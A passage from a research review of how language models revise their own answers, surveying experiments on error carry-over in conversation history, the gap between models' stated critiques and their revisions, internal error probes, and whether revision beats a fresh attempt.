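*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the effect of a model's own replies more directly, by comparing conversations that keep those replies with versions that leave them out. Keeping them lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 89.6% to 68.8%, and the small model Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama 4 Scout's rate fell by about 10 points, which was not statistically significant. Mistral-7B often kept saying at the end that it needed more information, as it had in earlier turns, although it now had everything it needed. In those cases it was not repeating a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a similar problem, "context pollution", in which errors and stylistic habits in a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones.

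Earlier errors can also make different errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition separately so that one early slip would not make every later turn count as wrong. They then replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong.

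The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect when the history was correct, but also became less accurate as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that because models are trained to predict likely text, a history full of mistakes makes them more likely to produce further mistakes. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

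Qwen3 models with thinking switched on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. This protection probably does not extend to self-refinement, where the model has to look at its old draft to revise it. Two other reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest in Laban and Hayashi's split conversations, and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking still fell short of its targets in the feedback experiment.

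More recent models also repeat errors already in the conversation. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems where the conversation already contained a wrong answer that nobody had flagged. Performance fell by 38% on mathematical questions about shapes and by 40% on programming problems. With smaller open models, over 75% of the wrong choices repeated the error in the conversation, and the models became more confident. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

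Some of the planted answers in Nam and colleagues' experiments were random, and in some conversations the user suggested them. The models therefore repeated answers that they would have been unlikely to produce themselves. This result and GPT-3.5's tendency to abandon right answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment are both hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply keep their own first answers. A model can change a right answer too readily or keep a wrong one too long, depending on what its context suggests.

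Most of these experiments use planted errors or artificial conversations. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examines errors that arose naturally, when two small models used an outdated value after the user had replaced it. Hiding the passage containing the old value corrected 13 of Qwen-7B's 29 errors and 34 of Llama-8B's 121, and made no case worse. The old text was therefore a cause of the errors that this corrected. The remaining errors, more than half of Qwen's and almost three-quarters of Llama's, had some other cause, or at least needed more than this to fix them.

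Tyen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the old draft is only part of the problem, since PaLM 2 often repeated a faulty step that was no longer in its context. Deleting the record of an error can even do harm when a model is working on something outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the error may still be there, for example in a file the model has changed.

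### Resistance or missing knowledge

The main objection to the inflexibility view is that a model may follow feedback as well as it can and still lack the knowledge or skill to reach the right answer. For example, a model that does not know the name of a river may not learn it from ten accurate explanations of why its guess is wrong, especially if a program has masked the name in those explanations. Its repeated wrong answers would look much like resistance to feedback.

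Models probably fail the base-16 multiplication task because they cannot add reliably in base 16, which would make them fail however closely they followed the feedback. Only the final sum was masked, so the feedback could include all the intermediate products, but no model scored above 20%.

The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems that were too complicated for the solver, and o4-mini put none of the Claude models' AIME failures in it. But o4-mini was given only the written attempts and the feedback, which do not directly show whether a solver could have carried out the missing step. Human annotators who read the same records would have had the same difficulty, so their 96% agreement does not settle the question.

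Jiang and colleagues' own data give the objection some support. They had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback and grouped the questions by how often it was right. On MMLU Pro, the model answered 257 questions correctly at most about a tenth of the time. With feedback, it eventually solved 69.6% of these, compared with 80% to 100% in every other group. By these figures, about 78 of the 103 questions that remained unsolved were ones the model could rarely answer without feedback.

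The model may have lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, or it may have been confidently wrong, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times also scores zero. Semantic entropy can help separate the two cases, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will often give scattered answers, whereas a confidently wrong model will repeat itself. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, feedback should help little on the questions with scattered answers, but accuracy improved most on those questions. This supports the inflexibility view, but only moderately, because the researchers measured entropy after the feedback.

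The multiple-choice results are harder to explain with this objection. A solver doesn't need to know chemistry to avoid an option that the feedback has marked wrong. A solver that keeps choosing such an option is failing to use information in its prompt.

On AIME and TriviaQA, where a solver cannot work through a short list of options, the experiment does not show how many failures came from resistance and how many from missing knowledge. Researchers could test this by giving the same feedback to a fresh copy of the model without the old attempts. If the fresh copy succeeded, the model must have had the necessary knowledge, and the old attempts must have caused the failure. Researchers could also use tasks on which the feedback leaves almost nothing to work out, such as meeting a word limit. Some models still return the same draft on such tasks.

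## The view that models lack awareness of their own work

Llama 4 Scout correctly restated the feedback on the rectangle problem, then repeated its old answer. Some researchers consider such cases typical. They argue that a critique is text about the model's work, and that writing one does not make the model follow it in the next draft.

The argument borrows a distinction from psychology between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own answers, traces the distinction to work by Nelson and Narens in 1990. A student who senses that she hasn't understood a chapter is monitoring. If she then spends another hour on it, she is controlling, but she could also notice the problem and stop studying. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a list of cognitive abilities to test in AI systems, puts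 noticing errors under monitoring and adjusting one's approach to correct them under control. In self-refinement, monitoring produces the critique, and any control has to appear in the revision.

In this research, "self-awareness" refers to a function. Weatherhead and colleagues ask only whether a model's output reliably shows that it has checked its work against the rules and changed it accordingly. When a model flags a fault, for example, its revision should avoid that fault. Passing this test doesn't require consciousness or anything else humanlike, and a conscious person could still fail it.

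### Rules that models state and then break

Weatherhead and colleagues chose a task with clear rules but no single right answer, because they suspected that mathematics and programming tests make reflection look better than it is. The models had to write questions like a well-known one from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks for the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, if the pair costs $1.10. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

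The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, each had to supply four questions in each of eight sessions. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer, one right answer, clear wording and simple mathematics, and it could not come from a published version of the test. The models had to invent the questions in half the sessions and find existing trick questions in the other half. Three models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them marked it invalid.

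The model that had written a failed question then explained the failure and wrote itself advice in three forms: an explanation, a set of keywords and step-by-step instructions. It replaced its failed questions four times, once with each form of advice and once with a plain request to try again. The average pass rate rose from 0.23 to 0.44.

That near doubling includes the questions that were already valid, and much of it comes from the extra attempts. The published pass rates imply that about 27% of the replacements were valid, compared with 23% of the first attempts. When the models had to invent questions, the rate fell slightly, from 17% to 13%. When they had to find existing riddles, it rose from 29% to 44%, so on that task the models probably made some use of being told that a question had failed. They could do this without writing themselves advice. Only the explanation beat the plain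 retry, and its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

The models repeated the same kind of fault in 484 of the 567 failed replacements (85.4%), but they would often have done so by chance because one kind was so common. If 85% of all failures were of one kind and 15% of another, two failures picked at random would match 74.5% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate by drawing the second failures at random from the mix they had observed for each task and form of advice, and got 74.7%, with a 95% range of 72.1% to 77.3%. Chance can therefore account for most of the repetition, but the models repeated their faults about 11 points more often than it predicts, well outside the 95% range.

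The lily-pad riddle illustrates the view better than any of these averages. In the usual version, the doubling pads cover the lake on day 48, and the question is when they covered half of it. The right answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. When o4-mini chose this riddle, its instructions described it as an expert in designing such tests and forbade it to copy from them, a rule its reasoning mentioned. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the information it needed. It did not check the riddle against that information, either before its first answer or after learning that the answer had failed.

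However, the example does not separate monitoring from control very cleanly. The model wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, so it had not noticed the fault. In a clean failure of control, the model would identify the lily-pad riddle as a copy in its critique and then use it again in its revision.

The measurements also have weaknesses. "Same kind of fault" is a broad category, since a model that copies the lily-pad riddle and then copies the bat and ball has repeated the category but not the question. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the grades, and their agreement was only moderate. Researchers usually measure this with

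κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two graders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The students scored 0.55 with each other before they discussed their differences, and their final labels scored 0.54 against those of the models. Because a single objection was enough to fail a question, one overstrict grader could reject a valid question and then reject its replacement for the same reason, and the model would appear to have repeated its mistake.

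Weatherhead and colleagues also report that models marketed for extended reasoning gained less from reflection than other models did (0.04 against 0.11). But in their table of results for each model, both groups gained about 0.22, so the safer reading is that reasoning models had no advantage on this task.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts the statement that the answer is 3 into the model's reply, which the model then continues. In the paper's example, the model corrects the error in the user's message but leaves it uncorrected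 in its own reply.

Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions to harder problems containing errors that language models had really made. The "blind spot" is the share of its success that a model loses when the error moves into its own reply:

*B* = 1 − *P*(right answer | error in own reply) / *P*(right answer | error in user's message).

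On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply, so *B* is about 57%. Its average *B* over the three sets was 41.4%, compared with 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

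| Questions | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Missing knowledge cannot explain these gaps. The question and the error are the same whether the error appears in the user's message or the model's own answer, so correcting it takes the same knowledge, which the models showed they had when they corrected the user. The word "Wait" doesn't identify the error or the right answer either, though it does suggest that something is wrong. Every answer in this test contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often the word would lead a model to give up a correct answer.

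It is less clear that authorship makes the difference. The model starts a fresh reply when the error is in the user's message, and a user who states an answer may seem to be asking for a check, whereas a model that has made the error in its own reply is partway through a turn it could end. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate who wrote the error from where it appears in the conversation, and attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

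Tsui found some basis for this role in the internal activity of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The error produced different activity in the model's own reply than in the user's message, and the difference followed a similar pattern across the three sets of questions. When Tsui subtracted this pattern while Llama 3.1 8B was processing an error in its own reply, the model's share of right answers on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. With the error in the user's message, the model got 65.2% right, so the pattern accounts for only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this pattern, so the word must work in some other way.

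Planted errors are also easier to recognise than a model's own, since few models would write that 1 + 1 is 3 on their own. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and placed them in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which shows that they had the knowledge to fix these errors but had not used it. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or misread the problem in the same way twice. Either way, the blind spot explains much less about real errors than one would expect from the 64.5% figure. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own reply than in the user's message.

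The blind spot applies only indirectly to self-refinement, because the loop returns the draft to the model as material to examine. An error in that draft is closer to an error in a user's message than to one in the model's own reply. The blind spot may help explain why a model can list faults that it didn't correct while writing, but it doesn't explain why a listed fault then remains in the revision. Once a revision starts to repeat a fault, though, the fault is again in the model's own reply, where Tsui's results suggest that a model without reasoning training is least likely to correct it.

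### Error signals inside the model

A model's written confidence may be a poor guide to the information in its internal computations. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether something is wrong. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong case as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

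Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such probes on models' solutions to mathematics problems. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Even a probe that used only the activations from the first step of a solution scored 0.79, while a classifier that used only the text of that step scored 0.59, so the activations contained information that was hard to find in the words.

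Qwen2.5-3B gave the best result, however. The probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on problems not used in training. Some of the signal may also reflect how hard a problem is for the model rather than whether the particular solution is wrong. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe did give wrong solutions a higher estimated chance of error, but for Qwen2.5-14B the difference was slight.

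Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to repair the errors, and largely failed. Adjusting the activations to remove the error signal raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Having two Qwen models revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points. Having them revise only the solutions that were actually wrong, which no probe can identify perfectly, raised it by one point. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates an error but does not provide a way to fix it.

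A simpler explanation for these small models is that they could seldom produce a better solution. Even perfectly targeted revision failed, with something outside the model doing the monitoring for them, so making them more aware of their errors would not have helped much. In the most extreme result, blending in activations from a correct solution reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to zero, but this may only show that the blend garbled its output.

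Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models register an error planted in an earlier answer. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and altered the answer to an early step, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. In every model, the best probe detected the altered answers with an AUROC above 0.98. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data, so it was not just recognising particular kinds of mistake. Yet with ordinary prompting the models never expressed doubt in their replies, and with a thinking mode switched on, Qwen3-4B did so in only 1–2% of cases.

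The same probe could not predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. Its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.53, no better than guessing. These figures are rough because each model faced 86 problems per condition and solved less than a third of them even without a planted error, so fewer than 30 could count as spoiled. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the altered step, the probe fired in 32–39% of cases instead of nearly all, but accuracy did not improve to match. They claim only that the information is present in the activations, and leave open whether the model uses it when writing its answer.

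A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of self-awareness, even in the functional sense. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, and it may pick up a regularity that plays no part in how the model writes. Testing whether the model relies on the signal requires an intervention, and such tests have given conflicting results. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The researchers first scrambled the model's internal record of its answer, which almost destroyed its ability to judge whether the answer was right. They then restored the activations only at the line break just after the answer. This brought back about three-quarters of the ability, so the signal there contributed to the model's judgement.

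### Correct judgement and wrong action

Tool use is a simpler setting for comparing judgement with action, because the model only has to decide whether to call a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. If a model failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions. The models' decisions did not match this measure of need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

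Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. At the point where the model chooses its next word, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns. In most cases where the model's action contradicted the first probe's prediction, the prediction was correct. Many of these mismatches occurred even when the probe was close to certain.

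The information could also improve the models' behaviour. When the researchers forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated a need, and blocked it otherwise, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's on factual questions fell from 28.7% to 15.9%. Unlike in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, an internal signal that the model had not acted on was good enough to act on, probably because calling a calculator is easy, whereas rewriting a wrong solution takes ability that the model may not have.

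It is more doubtful that the probe reads a *judgement*. Longer sums are harder, and a probe can learn that from the activations without the model assessing its own limits. The probes did worse on factual questions, whose wording gives few clues to their difficulty. Some of the mismatches are also hardly faults. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic was 41.7%, of which 38.2 points were cases where it used the calculator for a sum it could have done unaided, as a person with a calculator might.

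Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, made a similar comparison with larger models and no probes. They gave each model 1,076 tasks twice, once to name the tools it would need without doing the task, and once to do the task with the tools available. On tasks that needed no tools, such as translating or summarising, GPT-5 named none in 94.2% of cases but used none in only 58.5%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 68.1% and 32.7%.

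Several other models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o correctly named no tools in 24.4% of these tasks but used none in 46.5%, so its actions were more accurate than its judgements. If a model's stated judgement guided its actions, the two scores should be close. Wide gaps in both directions suggest that the judgement and the action are separate responses to separate prompts. The test is a fair analogy for critique and revision, except that in self-refinement the model has its critique in context when it writes the revision, whereas in Li and colleagues' test it did the task without its earlier judgement in context.

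### Judgements that do affect the next answer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that there is less evidence of control than of monitoring in language models, and that models often do not use monitoring signals to regulate their behavior. But two of the most careful experiments found nearly the opposite.

In the Google DeepMind study, researchers showed Gemma its own answer to a trivia question, asked whether it was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma labelled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had labelled incorrect, and only 27% of those it had labelled correct. In both cases, about a third of the changes produced the right answer. Gemma missed most of its errors, and when it did report one, it nearly always changed its answer but usually failed to find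 the correct one.

The other is *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, in which four open models solved mathematics problems and wrote down their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was between 95% and almost 100%. Confidence fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors, and in 1.6% or fewer of the other models' errors. The experimenter then replaced the confidence figure at the wrong step with either 10% or 95%. The low figure raised the rate of correct answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The same low figure after a correct step lowered the rate by up to 22.8 points. So a few words of doubt in a model's own reply can change what it writes next, whether or not the doubt is justified. But the models seldom wrote those words when they should have.

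*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* also reports that silent corrections were far more common than open ones. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer to 55–78% of school mathematics problems while leaving a planted error uncorrected in their reasoning, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. A model's commentary is therefore an unreliable record of its work, since it can describe a check that has no effect or omit a correction that took place.

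Prompts may strengthen the link between a model's commentary and its answer. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models plan, monitor and evaluate their work in explicit stages. They report three times as many successful self-corrections. People also preferred the resulting answers for their trustworthiness and self-awareness in 84% of comparisons. That preference is weak evidence of control, because people who read a fluent self-assessment cannot see whether it affected the answer.

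Human explanations raised GPT-4's success at repairing programs from about a third to a half, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the content of a critique has no effect on the next draft. The results better fit a weaker claim, that models can respond to a general signal that something is wrong by making a new attempt, but are much less reliable at turning a specific criticism into the change it requires. Gemma's verdicts and the inserted confidence figures are general signals, while the rule against copying, which o4-mini repeated and broke, required a specific check.

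These experiments do not directly test even the weaker claim. None of them compared revisions of the same faulty draft after an accurate critique and after an equally fluent critique of a different fault. If the revisions were much the same, the critique would be functioning only as a request to try again. The internal evidence is also limited because most of it comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Tsui's results for reasoning models give some reason to expect that models trained to check their work as they write would behave differently.

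## The view that revision without new information is only another attempt

If a critique works only as a request to try again, a revision should do about as well as a fresh attempt. Tao and colleagues argue that this happens because the model gets no new information. When it reviews its own answer, it has only the question, the answer and the weights that produced the answer, so it has no information about the right answer that wasn't available the first time. They therefore describe self-revision as "conditioned re-generation", in which the model answers again with its first answer in view. A list of faults would not change this, because it comes from the same model.

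### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues measure what a revision adds by the fall in cross-entropy. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, its cross-entropy on that question is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0 when the model is always right and grows as the right answer becomes rarer. They estimate *p* from ten runs. The information gain of revision *k* is then

Δ*I*ₖ = (−log₂ *p*ₖ₋₁) − (−log₂ *p*ₖ).

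Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time, both before and after one revision. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so the gain is 0. If a second revision lowers the probability of a right answer to 0.4, the cross-entropy rises to 1.32 bits and the gain is −0.32 bits.

As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, this measure only restates the change in accuracy on another scale, so it isn't separate evidence. They use it to put tasks with different scoring systems on one axis. It also doesn't quite match the theory behind it. They define the gain as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and interpret negative values as harm, but mutual information is never negative. They are measuring how well the model did, and a flat score can't show that the model had no information to use.

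### People and models under the same instructions

The experiment tested non-expert crowdworkers in India as well as the five models. Both groups rated 908 film reviews from 1 to 10, answered 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and answered 250 questions about the order of events. Each mathematics question came with an answer, possibly a wrong one, and the task was to pick the line of reasoning that led to it. In the second pass, both groups saw each question again with an earlier response and decided whether to change that response.

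| Task | People, first and second pass | Relative change, people | Relative change, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (mean squared error) | 2.43, then 2.00 | 17.8% better | 5.1% to 29.2% worse |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 83.0%, then 88.0% | 6.0% better | 1.8% worse to 0.6% better |
| Order of events (accuracy) | 38.2%, then 40.0% | 4.7% better | 3.0% worse to 2.2% better |

The human averages improved on every task, and no model improved consistently. People changed their answers less often than the models did, but more of their changes were improvements.

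Tao and colleagues then had each model answer everything again without seeing its first answer, and compared the results with those of revision. On mathematics, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could see its first answer (80.9% against 82.9%). On film ratings, all five did worse when they could see it. These results are good support for the view that revising an answer is no better than starting again. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the order of events when it could see its first answer (54.8% against 53.0%), a statistically significant gain that the paper's text does not mention.

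Revisions also tended to move towards what the model would usually write. When models revised each other's answers, the revisions helped if the reviser was stronger than the original author and otherwise often did harm. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe a similar result from a study of literary translation with nine models. Refinement improved the translations' fluency and style, but was less reliable at making them more faithful to the original. It moved the text towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting the draft's errors.

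People also received no new information, only the question and an earlier response, but they still improved. So the lack of new information cannot be the whole reason that the models failed to improve.

The human comparison also has weaknesses. People's first ratings of the films were less accurate than any model's, which left people more room to improve, and even their revised ratings were no better than most models' first ones. Some participants revised another person's response instead of their own. Tao and colleagues pooled both kinds of revision when they calculated how closely people agreed, and it isn't clear whether the averages in the table also include both. If they do, part of the human gain may come from seeing a second opinion, which is new information.

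People could also think for as long as they liked before changing an answer, while most of the models had little room to reason. The required format put the answer first and a comment of one or two sentences after it, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to give its revised answer before writing any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first, was already right on 94.8% of the mathematics questions. It had much more room to improve on questions about the order of events, but its accuracy there fell from 53.6% to 52.0% after revision.

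How often a model revises also depends heavily on the prompt. The models were told that the earlier response was another annotator's, even when it was their own, and were asked to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead asked models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and did less damage, though revision still made the ratings somewhat worse.

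Two newer models did no better on the mathematics questions. After a second pass, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, averaged over five runs. These drops are small, and GPT-5-mini had almost no room to improve.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong

The five original models changed their wrong mathematics answers far more often than their right ones, but this may not have improved their accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, then changes 4 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. It has changed 50% of its wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones. But if it replaces each of those wrong answers by picking at random among the three remaining options, it gains about three right answers and loses four.

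A model tends to repeat its answers to easy questions and vary its answers to hard ones, so answering twice would change more wrong answers than right ones. Tao and colleagues may therefore be too generous in treating the same pattern in revisions as clear evidence that the models can detect their errors. To separate detection from this effect, researchers would need to know how often a fresh attempt changes right and wrong answers.

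The oracle test supplies the missing information by telling the model whether its answer is right. This gives the model at most one bit of information, and slightly less on average if it is usually right. All five models were more accurate with this information than after unaided revision, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and up to 7.4 for GPT-4o. This supports the view that outside information matters.

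But the models often used the information badly, and three of the five corrected their wrong answers about as often as random guessing would have, or less often. The overall rates don't show whether they failed by keeping the rejected option or by switching to another wrong one. Tao and colleagues concede that missing information is only part of the problem when they write that a right-or-wrong signal is "often insufficient to overwrite a confident wrong prior".

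### Whether more thought can replace new information

Behind the argument is an idea close to a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If *X* is what a reasoner has, *Y* is what it wants to know, and *t* is anything it does to *X*, then

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information. Rereading and rewriting are both ways of processing what the model already has. A revision therefore can't reveal more about the right answer than the question and the first answer do together.

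The inequality hardly limits revision on a mathematics problem. The question already determines the answer, so even a perfect revision would satisfy the inequality. The model lacks the steps that lead from the question to the answer, and the inequality ignores the computation needed to find them because it assumes unlimited computing power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that takes this cost into account. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods that a reasoner is able to use. The usable information in *X* about *Y* is

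*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average surprise about *Y* that those methods can achieve with *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest they can achieve without it. Their example is an encrypted message. In the classical theory, the message reveals as much about the sender's plans as the original text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To an ordinary reader it is useless until someone does. Decryption brings in nothing from outside, but it creates information that the reader can use.

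*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with other cases. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms without external information, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the rules alone to play better than any human. A second look at an answer could help in the same way if the model uses it to do more work. The theory shows that this is possible but doesn't establish whether language models do it.

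There is some evidence that revising can work better than making another independent attempt, even without new information. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models either several independent attempts at a problem or the same number of attempts in sequence, each building on the last, with no outside feedback. The sequences were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the AIME 2025 competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six attempts in sequence and 30.0% with six independent ones.

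Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, and solving a hard competition problem can easily take more. An independent attempt that ran out of tokens was lost, while the next attempt in a sequence could continue from where the last one stopped. This probably explains much of the advantage of sequential attempts, since the gaps were mostly smaller on GPQA's science questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the value of reviewing errors, but quite strong evidence that a model can improve an answer by working on it for longer without new outside information.

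Other gains are smaller. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 80.3% to 83.1% on AIME 2024 when it answered four times, with its previous answer included in each new prompt. On a 30-question test, that is less than one extra question. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) describes a method that keeps short notes from earlier attempts on what worked and what to avoid. On AIME 2025, two models using it beat the majority vote of 64 independent attempts in all three runs, but the votes had already scored 96.7% and 93.3%, which left only one or two questions to gain.

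### Revision compared with a fresh attempt

Models often do less work on a second attempt. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with sequential ones for several reasoning models, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. Independent attempts did better both on AIME 2025, where they were combined by majority vote, and on programming problems, where software tests chose among them. When the models could see an earlier solution, they thought for much less time and often produced nearly the same solution again. On one problem, Qwen3-14B assumed in both its seventh and eighth attempts that certain sums of cubes were spread evenly, and both times answered 147 instead of the correct 735.

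The longer prompt did not cause the poor results, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code made no real difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the programming problems. On AIME, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to review its response, find problems and improve on them, and on programming the two worked about equally well. Asking for a critique therefore gained nothing over asking for another attempt, much as most forms of reflection failed to beat a plain retry in the trick-question experiment. More rounds of revision did still raise accuracy in some settings.

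Small models can do worse when shown their old draft. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this on 378 short programming tasks with three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. When a program failed, the model had up to eight retries and succeeded if any passed.

| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
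| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at its first attempt. Retrying without test results raised its score by 18.3 points, while retrying with them raised it by only 12.2, to 68.8%. A researcher who compared only the first attempt with the 68.8% would wrongly credit the test results with the gain. Models produced a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries when they saw their failed one, compared with 2–14% when they saw only the task. Verma attributes the lower scores to this anchoring. The disadvantage fades at 7 billion parameters, probably because a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point.

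Test results are new information from outside the model, but they added no significant benefit over a bare notice of failure at any of the three sizes, so new information was not enough to make revision work for these models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* found something similar for self-criticism on mathematics, though it compared against a vote among several attempts, which is harder to beat than a single retry. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 points lower with Self-Refine than with voting for the same number of tokens, and on harder problems it scored 6.3 points lower.

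Seeing a wrong draft harms larger models less, but it can still lower their accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft written by another model and told them to check it before solving the problem. On a set of AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% without the draft to 18.8% with it. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%, though these two barely changed on some other competition sets. In a further test, the models were told that the draft was wrong, and accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. For many models, revision can therefore be worse than "only another attempt", because seeing a bad draft can make them less accurate than starting without one.

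### Remembering a failed repair

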